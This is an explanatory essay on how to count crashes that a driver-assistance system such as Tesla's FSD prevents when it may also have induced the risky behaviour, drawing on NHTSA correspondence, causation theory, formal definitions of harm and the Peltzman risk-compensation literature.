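# Counting harms an AI prevented when it also enabled the risky behavior

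## When the same system creates a danger and then averts it

Some automated systems prevent accidents that they also made more likely. A car that steers itself makes it easier for the driver to doze off or text, but it may then brake in time to prevent a crash. To judge whether such a system does good, evaluators have to decide whether to count the avoided crash as a benefit, as nothing, or as a sign of trouble. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. Economists and traffic researchers have argued for half a century over whether people offset the protection of seat belts and better brakes by driving less carefully. The same question now arises for chatbots, software that reads medical scans, and the safety claims of AI companies. Driver assistance is the easiest place to begin because the danger is familiar and cars keep records.

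In September 2025, Tesla owners driving by hand began to see two new messages on their screens. One told drivers that the car had detected drowsiness and suggested that they "stay focused with FSD". The other appeared when the car drifted in its lane, and it offered FSD's help for the same purpose. FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The hacker greentheonly, who examines Tesla's updates, reported the change in software version 2025.32.3 on September 11 (CleanTechnica, 2025). InsideEVs described a purported screenshot in which the lane-drift message begins "Pull down to activate FSD (Supervised)", so a driver could apparently accept the suggestion with one movement. Landymore, in *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode*, called the approach contradictory because Tesla also warns that FSD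 needs a constantly alert driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the same worry. Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about the new function and asked for an answer by September 30. She was concerned that Tesla was promoting FSD to drivers who were drowsy or otherwise impaired, although the company had required an attentive driver at all times, both in its manuals and in earlier communications with NHTSA. She was also concerned that drivers would rely too heavily on a system that automates only part of the driving. She objected that by recommending FSD when the driver may be unable to supervise it, Tesla suggested that the car could drive without supervision. Topka asked whether Tesla still required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road, as its manuals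 state, and how it reconciled that rule with the new function.

Tesla's reply does not appear to be public, which would fit the company's usual practice. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), from the same investigation, a company lawyer wrote that Tesla "regularly requests confidential treatment" for such information, and sought it "in perpetuity" for material that included an internal analysis of how effective FSD is. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns a different Tesla reply that also has no public version. The notice dates from August, before the messages appeared, and the follow-up email was about robotaxis in Austin, as Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) shows.

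Sleepiness came up again in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a list of questions about FSD crashes in fog, glare and airborne dust. The agency asked about the accuracy of a Tesla post on X that said a computer "can never get sleepy" and must therefore make all driving decisions. It also asked which kinds of misuse Tesla had considered while developing FSD, and how the company keeps drivers ready to intervene. NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23, 2026 to answer that last question, according to the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

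In the same month, Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, citing 43 videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving Teslas, distinguished between the two messages. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he wrote that suggesting driver assistance to an alert person who drifts for a moment is fundamentally different from suggesting it to someone the car has just classed as drowsy. That seems right, because the alert driver can still supervise the system.

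### One driver, three possible records

Suppose a man is driving home late at night, steering by hand. The car detects that his eyelids are drooping and suggests FSD, and he switches it on. Ten minutes later he is asleep. The traffic ahead stops, the car brakes, and he wakes up unhurt.

An evaluator could count this as one harm prevented, because a crash was about to happen, the system intervened, and there was no crash. Most people, including the driver, would describe it this way.

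But suppose that without FSD the man would have opened a window, turned up the radio and pulled in at the next gas station. Then he would never have been asleep behind those tail lights. In that case, the system averted a danger it had created, and he ends the night about where he would have ended it anyway, so the right entry is zero.

The evaluator could instead record one danger created. For ten minutes, a heavy car drove at highway speed on software that requires supervision, with nobody supervising it. The braking worked this time, but other people will do what the driver did, and sooner or later one of them will be asleep when a situation arises that the software cannot handle. On this view, the safe outcome was partly luck, and the evaluator should record the ten minutes of unsupervised driving.

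Three terms help distinguish these cases. A *rescue* is an event in which a system intervenes and an imminent harm does not happen. *Pre-existing risk* is risky behavior that would have occurred without the system. *Induced risk* is risky behavior that occurs only because the system is available. The braking was a rescue in every version of the story, but the risk it rescued him from was pre-existing in some versions and induced in others.

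The car's log can't show whether the man would have pulled over or kept driving in a car without FSD. It may include the speed, the braking force and a camera's estimate that his eyes were closed, but these readings would be the same in either case.

Often the risk will be partly pre-existing and partly induced by the system. Without FSD, a man who would have driven home tired in any car might have nodded off for two seconds at a time with his hands on the wheel, waking whenever the car wandered. With FSD steering, nothing wakes him, and he sleeps for ten minutes. The system therefore induced much of his sleep, although he was already tired.

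Real events have the same ambiguity. Teslarati reported on a driver who followed a Tesla Model Y along a California interstate for more than fifteen minutes, trying to wake the woman inside. The site treated the episode as irresponsible use of the technology, but someone who believed she would have fallen asleep in any car could credit the technology with keeping her safe.

### What the car does and what the driver must still do

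The puzzle arises more with some kinds of automation than with others. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and the most important difference between them is whether the driver or the system monitors the road. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or briefly intervene. At Level 1 the car continuously controls either the steering or the speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must monitor the road throughout and take over whenever the system fails, even without a warning. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road. A Level 3 car may still require the driver to take over, a Level 4 car can operate without a driver within set areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car could do so anywhere.

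The version of FSD sold to customers is a Level 2 system, also called *partial automation*. *Automatic emergency braking* is Level 0 because it acts only when a collision is imminent. It gives drivers little to rely on, since the car will still leave its lane if nobody steers. Partial automation works throughout the trip, so it can change the driver's behavior throughout the trip. The car does nearly all of the work, but its safety still depends on a person with almost nothing to do. This problem mostly disappears in a true driverless car, which is designed to be safe even if the passenger is asleep.

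Cars with emergency braking normally keep it active during manual driving. If the man on the highway had dozed off while driving manually, the same car might have braked for the same tail lights. FSD would then deserve little of the credit, even if none of his drowsiness came from using it.

Manufacturers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive with *driver monitoring*, which uses sensors, usually a cabin camera, to estimate whether drivers are paying attention and alerts them if they are not. Tesla began using cabin cameras for this purpose in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving*, and it can block people from using FSD if they repeatedly ignore the alerts. However, Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes owners who defeat the camera with sunglasses or a folded banknote.

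Monitoring matters for scoring as well as for safety because it produces much of the data, but that data can mislead. According to the *Driver Drowsiness Warning* entry in Tesla's European manual, the warning operates only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and when Full Self-Driving (FSD) is not engaged. An analyst who compared warnings per mile in manual driving and under FSD would therefore find a rate of zero under FSD, no matter how many drivers were asleep.

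### Counting rescues and measuring harm

The simplest score for a safety system is the *gross count*, the number of rescues with nothing subtracted. Companies can often produce it from their own logs, and each rescue is a real event in which someone did not get hurt. The *net effect* is the total harm without the system minus the total harm with it, over the same population and the same period. A system could log a hundred rescues and have a net effect of ten, or of less than zero, if most of the hundred people were in danger only because they had the system.

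The gross count also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent or helped to cause. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles struck both from behind, and both drivers died. A tally of rescues omits such crashes, but a net figure has to include them, whatever made the cars stop. False alarms can also distort a tally by adding rescues that never happened. MobileSyrup mentions a Tesla owner who got the lane-drift message when, by his account, only the road surface had changed. If he had switched on FSD and arrived safely, the trip could have been counted as a rescue even though he had not been in danger.

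Neither number means much without *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the harms could occur: miles, trips or, for a chatbot, conversations. Rescues may double only because people drove twice as many miles. In its July 2026 request, NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for its total mileage for each month since July 2024, with separate figures for FSD, older driver-assistance modes and manual driving. Those figures would allow crash rates to be calculated for each mode, but they would not show how many FSD miles tired people drove only because FSD was available. Those miles can be a source of induced risk.

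### Who needs the answer

Regulators have to decide whether a design that invites misuse is defective. Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA what findings about Tesla's driver monitoring would lead it to require a recall. If the car saves a driver who dozed off, an agency that credits every rescue will count the case in the system's favor, while one that looks for induced risk will treat it as a reason for stricter monitoring. European regulators face the same decision. The Next Web reported that the Dutch regulator approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 and sealed its safety reasoning at Tesla's request, and that a vote of the whole European Union was expected in October. Because the reasoning is sealed, outsiders cannot check how the Dutch regulator weighed rescues against the behavior that made them necessary.

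A safety score can change how buyers use the system, and so change the safety it measures. Senator Markey's office (2026) said in a letter to NHTSA about Tesla's safety statistics that such claims may shape how people use FSD. Someone who has read that the system makes driving several times safer has a reason to trust it when tired, which may be when the figure applies least.

An insurer pays for crashes and hears little about the ones that were averted. If it cuts premiums because a system prevents many crashes, but the system also leads more sleepy people to drive, it will pay more in claims than it expected.

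A company that earns credit for each rescue has no reason to design its system to keep drowsy drivers out and some reason to invite them in. Electrek made a similar complaint about the drowsiness message, arguing that Tesla designed the monitoring to keep the feature on when it should have designed it to keep the driver awake. But a company that earned no credit for saving a dozing driver might lock such drivers out, and some of them would keep driving manually while half asleep.

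### Help for people who will drive anyway

The case for Tesla's message rests mainly on that last possibility. People drove tired long before any car could steer itself. The message goes to someone who is already drowsy while driving manually at speed, so at that moment FSD cannot have caused the drowsiness by taking over the work. The nearest safe place to stop may be miles away, and many drivers would ignore advice to stop. While they keep driving, the real alternatives are steering alone or using software that holds the lane and brakes for traffic, and it is hard to believe that steering alone is always safer. A rule that gives the software no credit would punish a company for helping people in a danger it did not create.

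The case against begins with the help's effect on the driver. Alexandra Mueller, who studies driver assistance at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Wired, in remarks that Landymore repeats, that making a drowsy person even less physically engaged "seems extremely counterproductive". Charlie Klauer of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also warned that giving tired people less to do could backfire. On this account, the message leads a drowsy driver to fall asleep. The prospect of help may also persuade someone to drive who would otherwise have taken a hotel room or a taxi. When the camera later detects that person's drooping eyelids, the drowsiness looks like a risk that existed before the car helped, although the person made the trip only because the car would help. A car can also suggest something other than more driving. Tesla's European manual gives the text of the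 drowsiness alert as "Take a break".

Both accounts are surely true of some drivers, and the disagreement is over how many. The experts base their warnings on what is known about fatigue and supervision in general, and they have no count of the people who accepted Tesla's offer. Tesla could collect such data in a trial by showing some drowsy drivers the suggestion to use FSD and others, chosen at random, the suggestion to take a break, then comparing how many in each group stopped, how many fell asleep, and how many crashed. The trial still would not identify the people who set out only because they owned the system, since both groups would include them.

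## What it means to say that a system prevented a harm

The usual test for prevention is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A system prevented a harm if the harm would have happened had the system not acted. The man asleep on the highway seems an easy case, because his car would have hit the stopped traffic if the system hadn't braked.

But "had the system not acted" is ambiguous. It could mean that the car fails to brake when the tail lights appear, with everything before that moment unchanged, including the man being asleep. It could also mean that the car never had FSD, in which case the evaluator has to work out how the whole drive would have gone from the moment he became drowsy. Suppose again that he would have pulled in at the next gas station. Then he would have crashed if the car had not braked, but he would have been fine if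 it had never had FSD. A company that counts him as saved and a critic who thinks the system did nothing for him may therefore agree on all the facts.

People tend, with some reason, to ask only about the moment of braking. When philosophers suppose that an event did not happen, they usually leave its causes in place, a rule that Hitchcock (2001) explains in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. Without this rule, someone could wrongly argue that if the car had not braked, the road must have been clear, so there would have been no crash and the braking prevented nothing. But the rule also leaves the man asleep, whatever put him to sleep, so an evaluator who considers rescues one at a time will credit the braking in full even when FSD caused the sleep.

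### Four drivers

In each of the following cases, FSD is on, the driver is unconscious, and the car brakes for stopped traffic. We assume for now that no other safety system would have braked instead.

| Driver | Crash if the car had not braked? | Crash if the car had never had FSD? |
|---|---|---|
| Dozes only because FSD is on | Yes | No |
| Would have dozed anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Faints | Yes | Yes |
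| Would have dozed anyway, beside a passenger ready to grab the wheel | No | No |

The two readings differ only for a man who dozes because FSD is on, which makes his risk induced. If he would have dozed in any car, the risk is pre-existing and FSD helped him on either reading.

The driver who faints is the clearest example of a rescue, because having little to do does not make a driver faint. The case is different if he knows he is prone to fainting and drives only because he has FSD. Without FSD, an unconscious driver would probably have left his lane within seconds and never reached those tail lights, so he would have had a different collision from the one the car avoided. An evaluator should therefore ask whether he would have come to harm during the drive, and how badly, rather than whether this particular crash would have happened. If he would only have scraped along a guardrail, the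 evaluator should not credit FSD with preventing a high-speed collision.

The alert passenger creates a different problem. If the car had not braked, she would have steered onto the shoulder, so by the simple test the braking prevented nothing. Yet the braking is what stopped the car. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. Hitchcock's example is a trainee assassin who shoots his victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died either way, but the trainee plainly killed him. Hitchcock explains why by holding fixed the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. If the trainee had not fired either, the victim would have lived. By the same reasoning, if we hold fixed that the passenger did not steer, the man would have crashed without the braking, so the braking did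 save him.

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes two relations that the word "cause" covers. One is dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, where the cause helps bring the effect about. The braking produced the stop, but the man's safety did not depend on it, because he had a passenger.

Dependence is the better guide for evaluating safety. If alert passengers would have saved everyone whom FSD saved, FSD would have made nobody safer, however well it braked. But an evaluator who removes one safeguard at a time can badly underestimate what the safeguards prevent. If FSD and automatic emergency braking would each have stopped the car without the other, removing either one leaves the man safe. Each then gets no credit, although he would have crashed if both were missing. The evaluator has to specify exactly what the imagined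 car lacks, and should also test the case where it lacks both.

### The boulder and the hiker

The driver who dozes only because of FSD is like the hiker in an example from the philosophy of causation. A boulder comes loose and rolls toward the hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder's fall did not save his life, even though it made him duck and ducking saved him, because without the fall he would never have been in danger. Hitchcock took the example from an early draft of Hall's paper.

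The example is a problem for the view that causation is *transitive*, meaning that if *a* causes *b* and *b* causes *c*, then *a* causes *c*. David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation is the best known, made transitivity part of his definition. Hitchcock rejects it, and common sense seems to support him. A company relies on transitivity when it reasons that its system caused the braking, that the braking saved the driver, and that the system therefore saved the driver. Both premises can be true of every rescue in a gross count even if the conclusion is false.

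Hitchcock describes the example with three variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: *F* for the boulder's fall, *D* for the hiker's ducking and *S* for his survival. Two equations connect them:

*D* = *F*

*S* = (not *F*) or *D*

The hiker ducks if the boulder falls, and he survives if either it does not fall or he ducks. Setting *F* to 0 (no fall) leaves *S* at 1 (survival), so his survival does not depend on the fall. But the assassin example shows that an effect need not depend on its cause, so Hitchcock adds a further test. He looks for an *active route*, a chain from cause to effect along which changing the cause would change the effect if any intermediate events on other chains stayed as they actually were. With the supervisor's inaction held fixed, the death depends on the trainee's shot, so there is an active route between them. The boulder example has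 no such route, because the hiker survives without the fall whether his ducking is held fixed or allowed to depend on the fall.

The dozing driver fits this pattern if FSD corresponds to the fall and braking to ducking. However, his sleep is a separate event between FSD and the danger, and it can have its own variable. If we hold the sleep fixed and remove FSD, nothing brakes for him. The route from FSD through the braking to his survival is then active, so FSD counts as a cause of his survival under Hitchcock's test, even though he would have been safe without it.

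Hitchcock saw that the same thing could happen to the hiker. One could add a variable for the boulder's presence a meter from the hiker's head, hold it fixed, and remove the fall. But this requires imagining a boulder that appears in midair, which Hitchcock considers too far-fetched, so he leaves the variable out. He makes an exception for a hillside that conceals a boulder launcher. There, a boulder could reach the hiker without falling first, so the fall could save his life by making him duck in time.

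People fall asleep at the wheel of ordinary cars, so it is natural to take seriously the possibility that this tired driver would have done so without FSD. But if he certainly would have pulled over, that possibility is irrelevant to whether FSD made him safer. Someone has to judge which kind of driver he was when choosing the inputs to the equations, so the equations can't be used to settle that question.

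Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argued more generally that standard accounts of this kind fail to distinguish the default state of an object or system from deviations from it. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, answered the critique and offered counterexamples to Hall's alternative theory. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but it is hard to discuss harm without some notion of a default.

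A related puzzle is how FSD causes the sleep. Steering helps keep a tired man awake, and FSD relieves him of the steering. This is *double prevention*, in which one thing prevents another from preventing a third. Hall's example is a fighter pilot who shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber. The bombing depends on what the fighter pilot did, but it is less clear that he caused it. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) argues that interrupting a prevention already under way is causation, while blocking one before it starts is not. On that view, FSD might cause the sleep of a man who switches it on while struggling to stay awake, but not of a man who has it on from his driveway. That may be right about the word "cause", but it would be a strange basis for a safety score, since both risks are induced if neither man would have slept without FSD.

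### Harm compared with what?

In 2022, two groups of researchers published formal definitions of harm with automated decisions in mind. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a *default action*. For a simple list of possible outcomes, their definition is:

harm = sum over *y\** of P(*y\** under the default, given what happened) × max{0, *U*(*y\**) − *U*(*y*)}

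Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y\** is a possible outcome under the default, and *U* is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, weighted by probability. Default outcomes that would have been no better count as zero. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. On average, benefit minus harm equals the utility of the action minus the utility of the default.

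The dozing driver's utility is 1 if he arrives unhurt and 0 if he crashes. He arrived unhurt, so FSD did him no harm under any default. The benefit is the probability that he would have crashed under the default. If the default is the same drive with the braking removed, the benefit is 1. If the default is a car without FSD, the benefit is 0 if he would certainly have pulled over, and 0.3 if there was a 30% chance that he would have driven on, dozed off and crashed.

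None of these figures includes the danger of the ten minutes he spent asleep, because nothing came of it. An evaluator can include that danger only by calculating harm in advance, as Richens and colleagues do by averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose that the software fails a sleeping driver once in a thousand such drives, and that without it he would have pulled over safely. Then putting him in the car with FSD has an expected harm of 0.001 and no expected benefit. Once he is home safe, the harm is zero, so an evaluator who scores drives only after they end will find no problem with the system until someone crashes.

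Richens and colleagues also let the evaluator ignore some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If the evaluator ignores the effect of FSD on the driver's behavior, the man is still asleep in the imagined car without FSD and crashes, so the benefit is 1. If the evaluator includes that effect, he pulls over and the benefit is 0. A gross count of rescues adds up benefits that ignore the change in behavior, whereas a net effect includes it. Richens and colleagues say people usually exclude a route because they do not regard its results as a natural consequence of the action. A manufacturer might exclude the change in behavior on the ground that sleeping at the wheel is the driver's own misconduct, but that argument is about responsibility and does not change how many people get hurt.

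In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility instead of the default action that Richens and colleagues use. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. It *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse. Their definition of causation lets the evaluator hold other events fixed, much as Hitchcock does with the assassins.

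The main example Beckers and colleagues use is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The manufacturer allows ten seconds for a driver to take over, so the car does not alert the driver, Bob, and steers into a safety fence, which injures him. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely, so by the manufacturer's account the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob adds a third option, alerting him. He believes he could have steered around the obstacle, and if he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues trace the disagreement to the list of options and do not try to resolve it.

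The dozing driver can have the same argument with Tesla. He arrived unhurt, so he suffered no harm if the default level is being unhurt. But suppose the car brakes so hard that he breaks his wrist, an outcome with a utility of 0.5. The braking did him no strict harm compared with not braking, which would have left him much worse off. But the offer of FSD strictly harmed him compared with a message telling him to take a break, which he would have obeyed. The result also depends on the default under the definition of Richens and colleagues. If the default is no braking, the benefit is 0.5 and the harm is zero. If it is the advice to take a break, the benefit is zero and the harm is 0.5.

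Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm means doing worse than a default action, the default action can never harm anyone. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines looks like the obvious default. Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default in that case. This correctly counts the reaction as a harm, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of default. The same problem could arise with cars if partial automation became standard and regulators took it as the default. A system that lulled drivers to sleep at the usual rate would then cause no harm by definition.

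Richens and colleagues reply that the definition proposed by Beckers and colleagues classifies too many actions as harmful. In their example, an officer does not swim out to save a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier because nobody has come for him, but another sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried, so he would have died either way. Yet the definition allows one to hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter never fired, and the officer's decision then counts as harming the soldier. The same method gives the car credit when a passenger was ready to grab the wheel. It identifies who or what produced the outcome, but it does so by comparing the world with one that could not have come about.

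The approach of Richens and colleagues is more useful for scoring rescues because it also defines benefit. Beckers and colleagues doubt that benefit is always the mirror image of harm and leave the question to a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They also doubt that one should always weight the harms to different people by probability and add them up, which is roughly what a crash statistic does.

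Neither group has a general rule for choosing the default, and both regard the flexibility as an advantage. Tesla's drowsiness message can count as a benefit or a harm under different defaults. Compared with a car that displays nothing, the message benefits drivers who would have kept driving manually and crashed. Compared with a car that recommends a break, it may harm drivers who would have taken one. Compared with a car that has no FSD, the evaluator must also consider people who would never have set out. The sensible default depends on what the regulator, buyer or company is deciding, but a claim that FSD "prevented" a crash is incomplete unless it states which default it uses.

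### Establishing a single rescue

To confirm that a car's automatic braking prevented a crash, an investigator would normally start with the car's log. Suppose it shows the car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) with stopped traffic 90 meters ahead. Without braking, the car would have reached the traffic in three seconds. If the driver's foot was off the pedals and the cabin video shows his eyes closed, it is fair to conclude that he would have crashed. Engineers can also simulate the scene without the braking to estimate the impact speed and, roughly, the injuries. They have to assume that he would not have woken at the last moment, but that is a modest assumption over three seconds.

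All of this evidence concerns what happens if the car fails to brake when its driver is already asleep. To simulate the drive without FSD, the engineers would have to model a driver who has been steering by hand. They would have to assume that he stays awake, nods off or stops for coffee, and the simulation could not test that assumption.

More data of the same kind would not help, because nobody can observe the same man on the same night both with and without FSD. Richens and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever we know what happened and want the probability that it would have been different without its supposed cause. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so survival rates alone are not enough to tell the treatments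 apart. But the first treatment kills nobody, while out of every 100 patients given the second, 10 die who would have lived without it. To know whether a particular patient died of the treatment or the disease, a doctor has to know how the treatment works.

An investigator would need similar knowledge of the driver. The best evidence is probably what he used to do when he got tired in a car that could not steer itself. Even that shows only what he would probably have done, because a man who pulled over on nine such nights may have kept going on the tenth.

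## How far people take more risk when they are better protected

Researchers can study how thousands of drivers respond when their cars become safer, even though nobody can be sure what one tired driver would have done in a different car. People have long suspected that drivers respond by taking less care. In a 1938 paper, Gibson and Crooks predicted that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers who can stop in a shorter distance soon learn to leave less room (quoted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

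*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. When the protection comes from safety rules or safety equipment, economists call it the *Peltzman effect*, after the economist Sam Peltzman. Its size is the *offset*, the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behavior:

offset = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ benefit expected with behavior unchanged)

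If engineers expect a device to prevent 100 deaths a year and it prevents 70, the offset is 30%. An offset of 100% means that the device saves nobody on balance, and anything higher means that it does net harm. But errors in the engineers' forecast make the offset wrong too. If the device could never have prevented more than 70 deaths, the formula still gives an offset of 30%, although nobody has changed their behavior.

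### Why protected people take less care

In Peltzman's theory, a driver sensibly trades some safety for getting home sooner by driving faster or following more closely, which Peltzman called *driving intensity*. If a new device makes crashes less deadly, each extra mile per hour adds less to his expected injury, so he drives a little faster, much as he would buy more of something whose price fell. The theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size, so he may give up a tenth of his new safety or all of it.

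People also take less risk when they are less protected. The economist David Henderson recalled on Econlib a family trip on which his daughter, then about seven, wanted to take off her seat belt to reach a book. He and his wife let her, but he slowed from at least 65 miles per hour to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, which he called *risk homeostasis*. In his theory, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. If a safer car lowers the risk they perceive, they take more risks until it returns to the target. In the long run, this offsets about 100% of the benefit of any measure that leaves the target unchanged, such as seat belts or wider roads. Wilde thought that only measures that change the target, such as rewards for driving without a crash, could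 produce lasting gains.

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier levels within a year. This shows that drivers took extra care while the roads felt strange, but people can relax as a task becomes familiar without having a fixed target for risk. Critics also complain that Wilde never explained how to measure the target. Without a measurement, a defender can explain away any lasting fall in deaths by saying that the target moved. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor wrote in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the three-way model of how people supposedly cancel out changes in risk had little empirical support, and that findings on the theory sometimes directly contradicted each other.

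*Moral hazard* is a change in behavior that occurs because someone else will bear the loss. The standard example is insurance. The insurer pays for crash damage and can't see how carefully the policyholder drives, so the policyholder has less reason to be careful, even though a crash would be just as violent. Peltzman's driver can also leave others to bear a loss, because his extra speed endangers pedestrians. But he would speed up even on an empty road, because the device protects him from part of the harm itself.

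These explanations all involve some weighing of risk, even if the driver barely notices it. *Automation complacency*, which means watching a machine less closely because it usually works, requires no decision to take a risk. In a 1997 simulator study by Stanton and colleagues, which Vrolix describes, drivers using cruise control that also kept its distance from the car ahead went no faster and followed no more closely than drivers without it, yet four of the twelve hit the car in front when the system failed. A driver who texts because he trusts the car to brake is compensating for risk, while one who stops watching because nothing has happened for an hour may never have chosen to take any. Either can need a rescue, but making the consequences of a crash worse should have more effect on the first driver.

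### Peltzman's 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman read the engineering studies as implying that annual highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without these features.

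To test this, Peltzman used US data from 1947 to 1972. He fitted an equation for the death rate before the rules took effect, using income, alcohol consumption, speed, the cost of accidents, the share of young drivers and a trend over time. He projected the equation forward to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and compared that with the actual number. The trend was important because the death rate per mile driven had been falling for decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted a decline already under way as an effect of the rules. He also compared states with one another.

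He found no net fall in deaths. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." In the data over time, though not in the comparison of states, fewer car occupants died than he had projected, but more pedestrians died and more accidents damaged only property. The extra pedestrian deaths roughly canceled out the occupant lives saved, so the offset was close to 100%.

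Peltzman's explanation was that protected drivers drove more intensely. He was less sure of this than that the benefit was missing. The two claims are separate because some buyers would have paid for seat belts without a law, which reduces the credit the law deserves even if nobody's driving changed. The abstract of his longer account in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is more cautious than the claim he became famous for.

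Pedestrian deaths are central to the argument because seat belts and padded dashboards don't protect pedestrians. Suppose a belt cuts the chance of dying in a given crash by 45%, a crash-test figure cited in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026). If belted drivers had 20% more crashes of the same severity, their risk of death would be 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66 times what it was before. Their risk would fall by 34% instead of 45%, so the extra crashes would offset about 24% of the belt's benefit. They would have to crash 82% more often to lose all of it. Pedestrians would face the full 20% increase with no added protection. A modest change in driving can therefore leave drivers safer and pedestrians in more danger, which is why later researchers looked for risk compensation in the deaths of people outside the car.

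### What the critics found

Peltzman's method depends heavily on the projected number of deaths. A slightly different equation that changes this projection by several percent can create or remove most of the effect he was looking for. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations for changes over time proved unstable when rebuilt. It also reports that he chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his two methods gave conflicting results on factors that mattered.

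Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, concluded that Peltzman's assumptions, model and data did not justify his findings. Robertson pointed to evidence that Peltzman had not considered and argued that it showed the safety standards did reduce deaths. He also rejected the theory that drivers take more risks when they are better protected, saying that the evidence did not support it.

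Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found more support for Peltzman's theory. They extended his data to 1981 and, as Vrolix describes, added factors such as car weight and the shares of driving on rural roads and on limited-access highways. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no offsetting behavior. Estimates from broadly the same approach thus ranged from almost complete offset to almost none, depending on the data and variables.

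Peltzman no longer defends the details of his study. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he called it "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the idea that people respond to safety rules with offsetting behavior, and says his critics dispute only its size in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson disputed the theory too. Peltzman also objects to being taken for an opponent of seat belts, since he has never told anyone not to wear one.

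Henderson raised a different objection at the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results. Driving faster saves time, so a driver who uses some of his extra safety to get home sooner has still gained something. This matters to an economist adding up all the gains and losses, but someone counting deaths can leave it out. A device with a high offset can therefore still be worth something to the people who use it, even though the offset is bad for a safety regulator.

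### Seat belt laws

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allowed a better test because they took effect in different places at different times. Some early results resembled Peltzman's. Harvey and Durbin studied monthly British casualties from 1969 to 1984, which included the start of Britain's seat belt law in January 1983. Vrolix reports that they found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause, since other things could have changed as well. Evans and Graham found a similar pattern in the United States. Laws were associated with about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants, but in states with weaker enforcement they were also associated with more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

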